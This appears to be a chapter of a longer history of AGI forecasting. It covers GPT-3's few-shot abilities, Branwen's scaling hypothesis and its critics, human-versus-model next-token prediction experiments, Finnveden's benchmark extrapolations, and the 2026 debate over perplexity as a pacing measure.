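On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples of each task. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. Smaller specialised models still did better on most tests, so a reader interested in practical performance could reasonably be unimpressed. Those who saw progress towards AGI were more interested that one model could attempt all of these tasks, and that a user could give it a new one in a few lines of text. Many of the people Karnofsky had spoken with by 2016 expected each ability to need its own insights, but GPT-3 could add numbers and unscramble words without having been designed to do either.

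Nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn from examples. OpenAI attributed the ability to its training text, which often repeats a task several times in a row, as in a page of sums or a list of words with their translations. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few items will predict the later ones better, so ordinary training strengthens this ability. OpenAI called this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

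The ability also grew with model size. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot accuracy rose faster than zero-shot accuracy as the models became larger. Larger models seemed to have more knowledge and also to make better use of the examples in a prompt. This gave forecasters a second trend to extrapolate, besides the falling loss. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, described GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples as surprising and "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

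It was less clear whether GPT-3 was learning anything new from the prompt or only recognising a task it had already met in training. OpenAI's researchers left this open and thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, because a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn French from. On some other tests, examples after the first added almost nothing. GPT-3 scored 99.6% on two-digit addition with one example and 100% with 50, which suggests that the example mainly showed it what kind of answer to give.

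The best evidence for real learning came from artificial tasks that are unlikely to occur on the web. In one, researchers inserted a random symbol or space between all the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. GPT-3 got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples. In another, they defined invented words and asked for a sentence using each. Given the definition that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream.

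*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives a simple example of the same ability in later models. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, so it must have detected that each example sum is one too high. The paper counts this as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine text they have seen. However, the task is only a small change to addition, which the model can already do.

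### Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra, who was then working on Open Philanthropy's forecast of transformative AI, was not persuaded that few-shot learning brought such AI much closer. Picking up a pattern from a prompt is the kind of learning a person does in seconds or minutes. Many jobs require mastering new skills over hours, as someone does with an unfamiliar game or programming tool, and Cotra thought few-shot learning was weak evidence about whether a model could do this.

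Everything GPT-3 could learn from a user had to fit into about 1,400 words, and none of it carried over to the next prompt, because the model's parameters did not change. It had been trained to adapt only within passages of that length. A developer could teach it more by fine-tuning it, but that usually takes thousands of examples, far more than a person needs. Its original training also used much more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

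One could reply that quick and slow learning differ only in degree, and that a larger model with a longer prompt would continue the trend. The 2020 results could not settle this, because SuperGLUE scores were still improving at 32 examples per task, when no more would fit in the prompt. The objection therefore shows only that GPT-3's few-shot scores were weak evidence that scaling would produce slower learning, not that scaling would fail to produce it. Someone who changed their AGI forecast because GPT-3 could "learn" needed a further reason to think that this ability would extend from minutes to hours.

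### From a quiet paper to a public sensation

OpenAI published the paper in May without a blog post, and few researchers outside the company showed much interest. In June, the company began letting selected users try GPT-3 through an online interface. Users did not need to know how to train a model, because they only had to type some text and the interface returned a continuation.

In July, users' demonstrations spread widely on social media. According to a later account by the Stanford AI Lab, people needed only a few hours to build applications that wrote code from plain-language descriptions, helped mock up apps or extended spreadsheet functions. Many people first heard of the model then, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* even gives July as the date OpenAI unveiled it. The philosopher David Chalmers called GPT-3 "one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced".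 In *The New York Times*, Farhad Manjoo found its abilities "more than a little terrifying".

The demonstrations added evidence about programming, which the paper had not tested. But they were hard to weigh as evidence for a forecast, because users shared their most impressive results and rarely said how many attempts had failed. Critics soon collected examples of GPT-3 failing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lower expectations for GPT-3, though not for its successors. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he wrote on Twitter on 19 July, adding that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He also said in the tweet that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was only an early glimpse.

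## The argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding

GPT-3 had abilities that nobody had designed into it, but a forecaster also needs a reason to expect more of them from larger models. Branwen gave the best-known one in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay calls it the pretraining thesis, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns only to predict text. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

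1. Human writing depends on facts, logic, cause and effect, and what people know and want.
2. A model in training learns the simplest regularities first, because they occur often and lower the loss most.
3. Once it has learned them, more and more of its remaining errors occur where only knowledge or reasoning would help.
4. Larger models with more data keep removing errors.
5. A model that eventually predicts every text as well as a person does must therefore understand what people understand.

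### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Branwen describes the stages of learning in bits per character. The figures are only illustrative and come from watching small networks that predict one character at a time, whereas GPT-3 predicts tokens.

| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes are equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space occurs |
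| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plus punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences can pass for human writing |
| About 0.7 | What people know, since this is Branwen's figure for human prediction |

The early gains are quick because every character the model reads is evidence about how common "e" is. Later gains depend on rarer evidence and barely change the average loss. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, but a model that picked "he" or "she" at random would do only one bit worse than a model that always picked correctly. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. Branwen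 estimates that if a story describes someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". He estimates the gap between a good model and a person at more than 0.4 bits, and says it contains everything the model still gets wrong, from ice cream that melts in a freezer to the motives of a dozen scheming dinner guests. He compares this with human decisions. Most people handle everyday actions equally well, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison, so a small average improvement matters greatly if it affects the right choices.

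The argument explains how a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability, but any particular fall may not bring one, because a model can also reduce its loss by a tenth of a bit by learning more names and stock phrases.

### Why a large network might learn rules instead of memorising

A network with 175 billion parameters can store a great deal of text, so it is not obvious why it would learn anything more general. Branwen's explanation is that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models that each predict the data differently. Many of them fit coincidences in the training text, but their errors average out, so the network as a whole tends toward simple solutions.

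The network still memorises first, because memorising is quickest to learn. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. For a small collection of text, the stored sums are good enough. For text from much of the web, the list would have to grow until it took up more space than the method, and at some point the network would switch to the method. Branwen explains few-shot learning in the same way. When tasks vary enough, learning how to pick up a task takes less space than learning each one separately.

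GPT-3's arithmetic partly fits this account. There are about 8,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough to memorize, but 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so its high accuracy on three-digit sums suggests that it learned something more general than a list of answers. It did much worse on five-digit sums, but Branwen attributes part of that failure to the way tokens split up numbers. He reports that adding commas to the numbers helped markedly.

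The essay also cites experiments with video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one individually and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. This is good evidence that varied data can force a network to generalise. The idea of smaller models averaging out is more speculative, and Branwen offered it as a suggestion on a heavily debated question.

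### The strong and the weak scaling hypothesis

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that researchers need only train ever larger networks of one design that works at any size, and that more sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. The essay compares this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

The weak scaling hypothesis is Branwen's description of what DeepMind believed, not a statement by the company. On this view, AGI needs several different algorithms that roughly correspond to the parts of a mammalian brain. Each may need enormous computing power, but researchers must still invent them one at a time and fit them together. Branwen expected this to take DeepMind another decade or two.

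If the strong hypothesis is true, the date of AGI depends mainly on how quickly computing power and spending grow. If the weak one is true, it also depends on inventions, which scaling curves cannot predict. GPT-3 was evidence for the strong hypothesis, since one uniform network had learned to translate, add and answer trivia questions. But someone who held the weak hypothesis could accept GPT-3 as an excellent language component and still ask where long-term memory, or the ability to learn from rewards, would come from.

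Branwen called GPT-3's method "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. In the essay, he imagined successors that learn from text, video and robotics, and that learn to plan and act by trial and error.

The LessWrong writer orthonormal made a related case in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* (July 2020). Children pass through stages such as object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) and theory of mind (knowing that other people have their own beliefs), and the post suggests that networks like GPT-3 pass through comparable stages as they grow. They learned grammar first, then sensible content, then tone and the voice of a particular author. They could also keep to a topic for a phrase before they could for a sentence or a paragraph. Before GPT-3, orthonormal had thought that transformative AI might need one or two more conceptual breakthroughs. After it, orthonormal thought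 that it might need none, if a moderate number of further stages would be enough.

The post left open how many stages remained, and three generations of models were too few to estimate the number. The comparison with children is also loose, because GPT-3 did not acquire abilities in the order children do. It could write news articles that readers took for human work, but it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A forecaster therefore could not use its "stage" to predict which abilities would come next.

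### The doubts Branwen admitted

Branwen called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because it felt like a magic trick. Theorists already had designs, such as AIXI, that could solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Predicting text could also have worked only in theory. The necessary text might not exist, or models might improve so slowly with scale that no affordable one would get far. The networks might be unable to represent abstractions at all. Or a model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason.

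Branwen set these doubts aside mainly because of GPT-3. It weakened the worry about shallow curves, because the loss had kept falling as predicted up to 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. It did much less to answer the worry about the supply of text, which became more serious in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that large models need far more text than developers had assumed.

The worry about facts also persisted in a sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), where Branwen wrote that a GPT model memorises "an incredible number of facts" before reasoning becomes worth learning. Knowing facts lowers the loss a great deal, while correct reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next token. This fits the idea that the last reductions in loss require the deepest understanding, but it also means that a model could improve for a long time mainly by learning more facts.

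### How well people predict text

The figure of 0.7 bits per character matters to forecasters because it appears to show how low the loss must go. It lies near the bottom of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951. Shannon wanted to know how predictable English would be to an ideal predictor. As a substitute for one, he had his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver guess the text of a biography of Thomas Jefferson.

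In a footnote, Branwen used a different benchmark, on which GPT-3's error was about twice a person's. This would place human loss at about 0.86 nats per token, which the scaling formula predicts at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached that level in 2027, though Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible.

The essay's main human benchmark is 0.7 bits per character. Tokens in web text average about 4.5 characters, so this is about 3.15 bits, or 2.18 nats, per token. GPT-3's loss was lower, at 1.73 nats. By this rough conversion, GPT-3 had already beaten the benchmark, even though it plainly did not understand everything a person does.

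The evidence behind the footnote was also weak. One of its sources was an estimate that people have a perplexity of 12 per word. That estimate came from asking people how human various sentences seemed, fitting a curve to the ratings that some early language models received, and extending the curve far beyond the best of them. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) rejected this method and tested people directly.

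In the first experiment, 60 people read random web pages one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

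No person can give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, as a language model does, so the second experiment asked 54 people for relative probabilities. A player saw the start of a text and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from the smallest version of GPT-2, and chose one of 11 percentages for how likely the first candidate was to be right. The calculation then used the formula

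probability of the true token = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

where each r is how likely a token is compared with the true one, which itself counts as 1. If the only alternatives were half and a quarter as likely as the true token, its probability would be 1/1.75, or 57%. The researchers asked about roughly ten alternatives per text and weighted the answers to stand in for the whole vocabulary. People did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

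Both experiments probably understate human ability. Players were not used to tokens, which often break words in odd places, and the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. In the second, the scoring heavily penalized overconfident answers, and some players found it hard to understand. The researchers thought that with enough practice some people might beat a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but probably not a much larger one. In a later comment on the original forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Roger wrote that the first results were "slightly overstated" but that the conclusion held.

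Other commenters on the post objected to the comparison itself. One objection was that when people call a program superhuman at Go, they are comparing it with players who have trained for years. Another was that the brain might predict language very well internally, even if a person cannot turn those predictions into percentages in an unfamiliar game. The second objection may be right, but forecasters still cannot use the milestone, because nobody knows how to measure the brain's internal loss.

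Later work on reading helps explain how models came to predict text better than people. Readers take longer over words they did not expect, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with people's reading times. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that better predictors used to match reading times more closely, but that from about 2022 further improvement made the match worse. They attribute this to the models' memory. A model that has read trillions of words is likely to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can recall a name from thousands of words earlier, while many readers can do neither. If they are right, some of the models' advantage over people comes from remembering more, which does not require better understanding.

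### What remains of "human-level loss"

The experiments showed that human-level loss is a poor milestone for AGI, because small models passed it while still writing less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor must assign probabilities to every plausible continuation, including those that differ only in word choices no reader would care about.

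Branwen's conclusion does not follow from a low average loss. The essay describes a model that predicts as well as a person "for every string", and such a model could do any writing job. But researchers measure loss as an average over many texts. A model could gain 0.1 bits per character over a person by predicting names and word choice better, lose 0.01 by confusing who is alive and who is dead, and still have a much lower average loss.

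The rest of the argument still holds, because a model with a loss below the human average still makes errors, and some of them come from poor reasoning. *quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a perfect predictor would have to model the thoughts behind a text, which is far beyond what any person can do. It adds that nobody knows whether scaling current methods would come close to perfect prediction. A model would therefore probably need a loss below the human average to reason as well as a person, but how far below is unknown, and the figure of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute has no sound basis.

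Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post, proposed a different milestone, the point at which human judges can no longer tell long stretches of a model's writing from real text. This would test coherence directly, and a model that passed could replace human writers. But forecasters liked loss mainly because they could extrapolate it with a formula, and Barnett's milestone would give up that advantage.

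### Later assessments

By the time of the sequel in May 2022, several organisations had built models on GPT-3's scale, and Branwen wrote that "the curves have not bent". Branwen also made predictions for the next two years and later annotated them. Branwen considers the most important mistake to be the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, soon made them willing to do so. Branwen also predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images, and in 2025 marked this prediction as not yet proven.

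In the original essay, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would start a race towards models a hundred times larger that also learned from video and by trial and error, and in October 2025 added the answer "Roughly, yes". This supports the forecast that scaling would continue, but it is weaker evidence that predicting text well enough requires understanding, since models that also learn by trial and error may owe some of their abilities to that training.

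Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still holds a version of the pretraining thesis. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the approximate losses OpenAI disclosed: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test text was OpenAI's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). These figures are therefore not comparable with bits per character of English, but they fit Branwen's claim that small, late reductions in loss can matter a great deal.

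Those models differed in more than loss, however. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the two effects using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on a combined index of abilities still rose over time, about half as fast as the best scores among all the downloadable reasoning models. Models with the same loss can therefore have quite different abilities, depending on when and how their developers finished them.

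## Why lower prediction error did not tell forecasters what a model could do

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but a timeline for AGI depends on when models will be able to do most human work. To derive a timeline from loss, a forecaster needs to know which abilities appear at which loss, and in 2020 nobody did. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss to about 1.24 nats per token. Branwen answered "I don't know" to the question of what such a model would be able to do, and "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone else knew.

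### The step without evidence

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing when it appeared, wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* in July 2021 and posted it, unfinished, that November. The essay reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data, without new ideas, so someone will do it.
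2. This could continue until the only loss left is the true randomness of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. For example, it could write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, because it would have to predict such textbooks.
4. Affordable increases in scale lower the loss enough to make models noticeably smarter.

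nostalgebraist agreed with the first three steps, while admitting that there was little evidence either way on how far the loss could fall. The disagreement was about the fourth, which is the only one that says anything about dates. Steps 2 and 3 could be true even if a noticeable gain in intelligence required a hundred more tenfold increases in compute. They could also be true if the abilities that matter for AGI appeared only in the last sliver of loss, where the differences between models are too small to measure. Branwen's claim that "the last bits are deepest" makes this second possibility more worrying. If the final reductions in loss bring the most important abilities, the earlier ones say little about when those abilities will arrive.

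The usual evidence for step 4 was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Branwen argued that GPT-3 had gained a great deal by halving GPT-2's loss, and asked what a further fall of about 30% would bring. But the halving came from an error in units, and the corrected figure, a fall of about a quarter, still compares losses on different test texts. A fairer comparison is with a smaller version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's size. On the same test text, its loss was about 2.2 nats and GPT-3's was 1.73, about a fifth lower.

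This correction strengthens the enthusiasts' case. On the corrected figures, the next thousandfold increase in compute would cut loss by 28%, compared with a fifth for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whereas Branwen's figures implied a smaller improvement than that step had brought. If equal percentage falls in loss bring equal gains in ability, a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute should improve on GPT-3 by more than GPT-3 improved on GPT-2. But the only evidence for this assumption was a single pair of models.

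### Whether GPT-3's scores measured its abilities

nostalgebraist also questioned how anyone knew that GPT-3 was smarter. To find out whether a mouse can learn a maze, a researcher puts food at the end, which gives the mouse a reason to show what it can do. A prompt gives a language model no such reason. The model's training pushes it to continue a text as its writer would have done, including the writer's mistakes, so a wrong answer may mean only that the prompt looked like the work of someone who would get it wrong.

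This makes prompting likely to understate what any model can do. It may also overstate the benefit of scale. Larger models are better at inferring the task from a prompt, so some of the gain in their scores may come from that rather than from greater skill at the task. The pseudonymous researcher janus found that when GPT-3 was given an instruction to translate but no examples, it often did not attempt a translation, and returned a blank line or repeated the French. OpenAI's average scores could not distinguish these failures from poor translations. Adding examples raised the score, but they seemed mostly to make the task clear to a model that could already translate competently.

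Fine-tuning shows a model exactly which outputs count. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. nostalgebraist thought that either GPT-3 could do much more than its scores suggested, or its extra parameters had added hardly any intelligence. A note added in November 2021 mentions a method from that March that finds a good prompt by training instead of by hand. With this method, GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. That favours the first possibility, although nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

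Branwen measured models more informally, by how many samples one has to read to find a good one. A reader had to read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth keeping, but only about five by GPT-3. nostalgebraist replied that such ratios don't show how a model fails. A student who scores 50% on a mathematics test has usually learned half the material, but a language model with the same score might be able to solve every problem and still fail at random, or fail whenever a question says "solve for X" instead of "find X".

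After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist had come to think that larger models made the same absurd mistakes as smaller ones, but less often. One GPT-3 sample starts as an accurate encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, moves into an invented plot in which Dumbledore dies and later appears alive in hospital, and ends as a film review. On this view, readers had trouble identifying GPT-3's news articles because most were unremarkable, even though a few went badly wrong.

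Preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, soon also corrected the essay's account of arithmetic as the only known ability that appeared suddenly. They included two tasks on which performance improved smoothly and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

nostalgebraist expected larger models to automate routine writing tasks but to remain weak at abstract reasoning, and thought that "little will come of it". This forecast was wrong. By 2026 OpenAI's models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. Developers had by then added a great deal of training by trial and error, however, so the forecast's failure does not show that lower loss alone would have been enough. The criticism of step 4 also still stands as a description of 2021, when the enthusiasts had one encouraging comparison and no measured relation between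 loss and intelligence.

### Finnveden's projection from loss to test scores

Lukas Finnveden had tried to measure part of that relation seven months before nostalgebraist wrote the essay. In December 2020, Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the few-shot scores of OpenAI's eight models and projected them to much larger ones. Because tests differ in how well a model can do by guessing, he first put them on a common scale:

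normalised score = (accuracy − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)

GPT-3 scored 77.7% on the pronoun test Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%. On a scale where guessing counts as 0% and the maximum score counts as 100%, this becomes 55% if the maximum is a perfect score. Where a human score was available, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it.

He then averaged the scores within each of 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and weighted the categories equally. OpenAI had instead weighted every test equally. Arithmetic had ten tests, while the average category had about four and a half, so the sudden rise in arithmetic scores had a large effect on OpenAI's overall average. Under his method, most of the apparent acceleration at GPT-3's size disappeared.

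Finnveden plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss rather than against model size. All eight models had been trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which was plenty for the small models but barely enough for GPT-3. A trend line based on size would therefore have understated how much a larger model would gain if it were trained on enough data.

Performance in most categories rose along roughly straight lines and at similar rates, and GPT-3 did about as well as one would have predicted from the smaller models' results. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and adversarial inference. Finnveden thought the first two had jumped because they were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. He therefore expected fewer surprises in abilities that depend on doing many different things well.

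To extend the trends, Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves. A straight line probably reaches scores above 90% too soon, since progress usually slows near the maximum. He considered the S-curves, which start to slow at 50%, a more sensible central guess but probably a little pessimistic. The data were not enough to determine which was right, because it is very hard to tell where an S-curve will bend before it bends.

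Finnveden's last step was to estimate how much compute each level of loss would require. Finnveden used Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss as a function of both model size and data, and chose the combination that required the least compute for each loss. Under this formula, a model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues' own rule for dividing compute between model size and data gave 2.3 times, and the 2022 correction gave about ten times, so Finnveden's figure was closer to the correction than theirs.

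He assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which puts the cost of GPT-3's training compute at about $1.3 million. The table shows when he expected one model to come close to the maximum on these tests.

| Compute compared with GPT-3 | Approximate cost at 2020 prices | Near-maximum scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $130 million | Would be somewhat surprising |
| 10,000 times | $13 billion | Possible |
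| 100,000 to 1 million times | $130 billion to $1.3 trillion | More likely than not |

Finnveden expected better methods, after allowing for problems such as a shortage of text, to cut the cost in the last row to $10–100 billion. Cheaper hardware would cut it to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. For comparison, Google had about $130 billion in cash. Accepting or rejecting these adjustments could determine whether a forecaster expected a company to build such a model by 2030 or doubted that anyone would ever pay for it.

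The supply of text seemed a manageable constraint. Common Crawl contained slightly more than a trillion tokens, and the 40 million titles in Google Books might add almost four trillion words. The cost of running the model could matter more. OpenAI charged one cent for 250 GPT-3 tokens, or about 180 words. If prices rose in proportion to size, a model 180 times larger would cost a cent per word, about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute.

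### How far Finnveden's result was from a timeline

Near-maximum scores on these tests would not amount to AGI. Finnveden thought that a model with such scores could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming, but probably could not automate most economic activity. None of the tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas. Models had also often done well on benchmarks by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions instead of reasoning as a person would. Finnveden considered such shortcuts less likely if one model did well on almost all the tests after seeing no more than 100 examples of each.

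He used the projections to check one forecast of transformative AI. The projected scores approached the maximum at a model size close to the median estimate in the biological anchors report, which he took as some evidence for that estimate. This inference depended on treating the tests as a sample of everything people can do in a fraction of a second, and he was unsure about doing so.

The method also assumed that small models trained on plenty of text would not do systematically better or worse on the tests than large models with the same loss. Later research supports Finnveden's assumption. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, loss predicted how well models used examples in the prompt, regardless of their size. But these models, like GPT-3, had only learned to predict text. The assumption did not cover models with further training of a different kind, which nearly all the leading models had by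 2026.

### Why an average is easier to predict than a single score

Research since 2024 has found a close relation between loss and average scores. Across 31 public models from different organisations and 12 benchmarks, average scores rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it. But when researchers pooled existing data on how scores on individual tasks change with loss, they found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

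Multiple-choice tests show one reason. Loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to the correct continuation, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong answers on offer. In this invented example, a larger model predicts the correct answer better and still gets the question wrong:

| | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the best wrong answer | Loss on the correct answer | Result |
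|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 5% | 2.30 nats | Right |
| Larger model | 20% | 25% | 1.61 nats | Wrong |

To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark, a forecaster would have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which the scaling laws do not cover. In experiments with five families of models and twelve such benchmarks, each step in converting probabilities into a score weakened the relation with scale.

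Accuracy can also jump on tasks with long answers, because every part of the answer has to be right. Between OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3, accuracy on three-digit addition rose tenfold, from 8% to 80%. On the rough assumption that each of three digits is equally likely to be right, accuracy per digit roughly doubled, from 44% to 93%, which is still a large gain but far less abrupt.

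These findings help explain why performance looked so regular in Finnveden's categories but not in arithmetic. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps on individual tasks. This is only partly reassuring for AGI forecasts, because an average can rise steadily while one ability that most jobs require, such as keeping to a plan for several days, stays near zero.

### The dispute over perplexity in 2026

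In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. To support the proposal, he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss figures are in nats. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 therefore means that it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. Models began to solve long-open mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. A forecaster could not have inferred from that ten-point difference what the later models could do.

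Pachocki connected levels of loss with abilities only after observing those abilities. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), he linked a loss of 0.99 with fluent conversation, 0.91 with effective step-by-step reasoning, and anything below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, including some for which no tests yet exist. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

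It would have been hard even to predict when models would reach a given loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The scaling laws relate loss to compute and data, so to predict a date, forecasters also have to predict how quickly developers will add both and improve their methods.

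The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Newer models divide text into different tokens, which changes the loss per token unless OpenAI corrected for it. Mowshowitz also notes that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models have trained on more code, so they might improve on OpenAI's sample without improving as much elsewhere. Ivanov tested a related possibility by measuring the losses of models with downloadable parameters on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. The results were similar for all three, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, but this is not a direct test of OpenAI's models.

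A different problem is that OpenAI's models improved greatly during the years when their loss hardly moved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, almost three years older. In Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, the clearest evidence comes from setting losses beside scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

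| Model | Approximate loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 did not have this training. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, as its lower loss would suggest, but lower than both o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

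Ivanov estimated the size of this effect from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A formula using only a model's loss before further training and its release date explained 90% of the variation in its score on a similar index. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that ratio also holds for the leading companies' models, a fixed limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warned that it might not, especially if a limit pushed companies to work only on other methods.

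Kaplan similarly objected that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and that companies could also change the measured loss by altering the training data or the format of the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) described the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens. The three still thought a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing.

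Loss still has some use in forecasting. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says that it can predict how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledged that loss does not reflect later training or correspond directly to practical tasks. He also acknowledged that nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is due to randomness, and that close to the floor set by this randomness, a small fall in loss might bring a very large gain in intelligence. If so, the abilities gained from past falls in loss would be a poor guide to those gained from future ones.

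## The argument that far larger models were already affordable

Nobody knew what a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute could do, but forecasters could still ask when someone might build one. Moravec and others who reasoned from hardware had waited for chips to become cheap. In July 2020, *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) argued that large companies could already pay for such a model.

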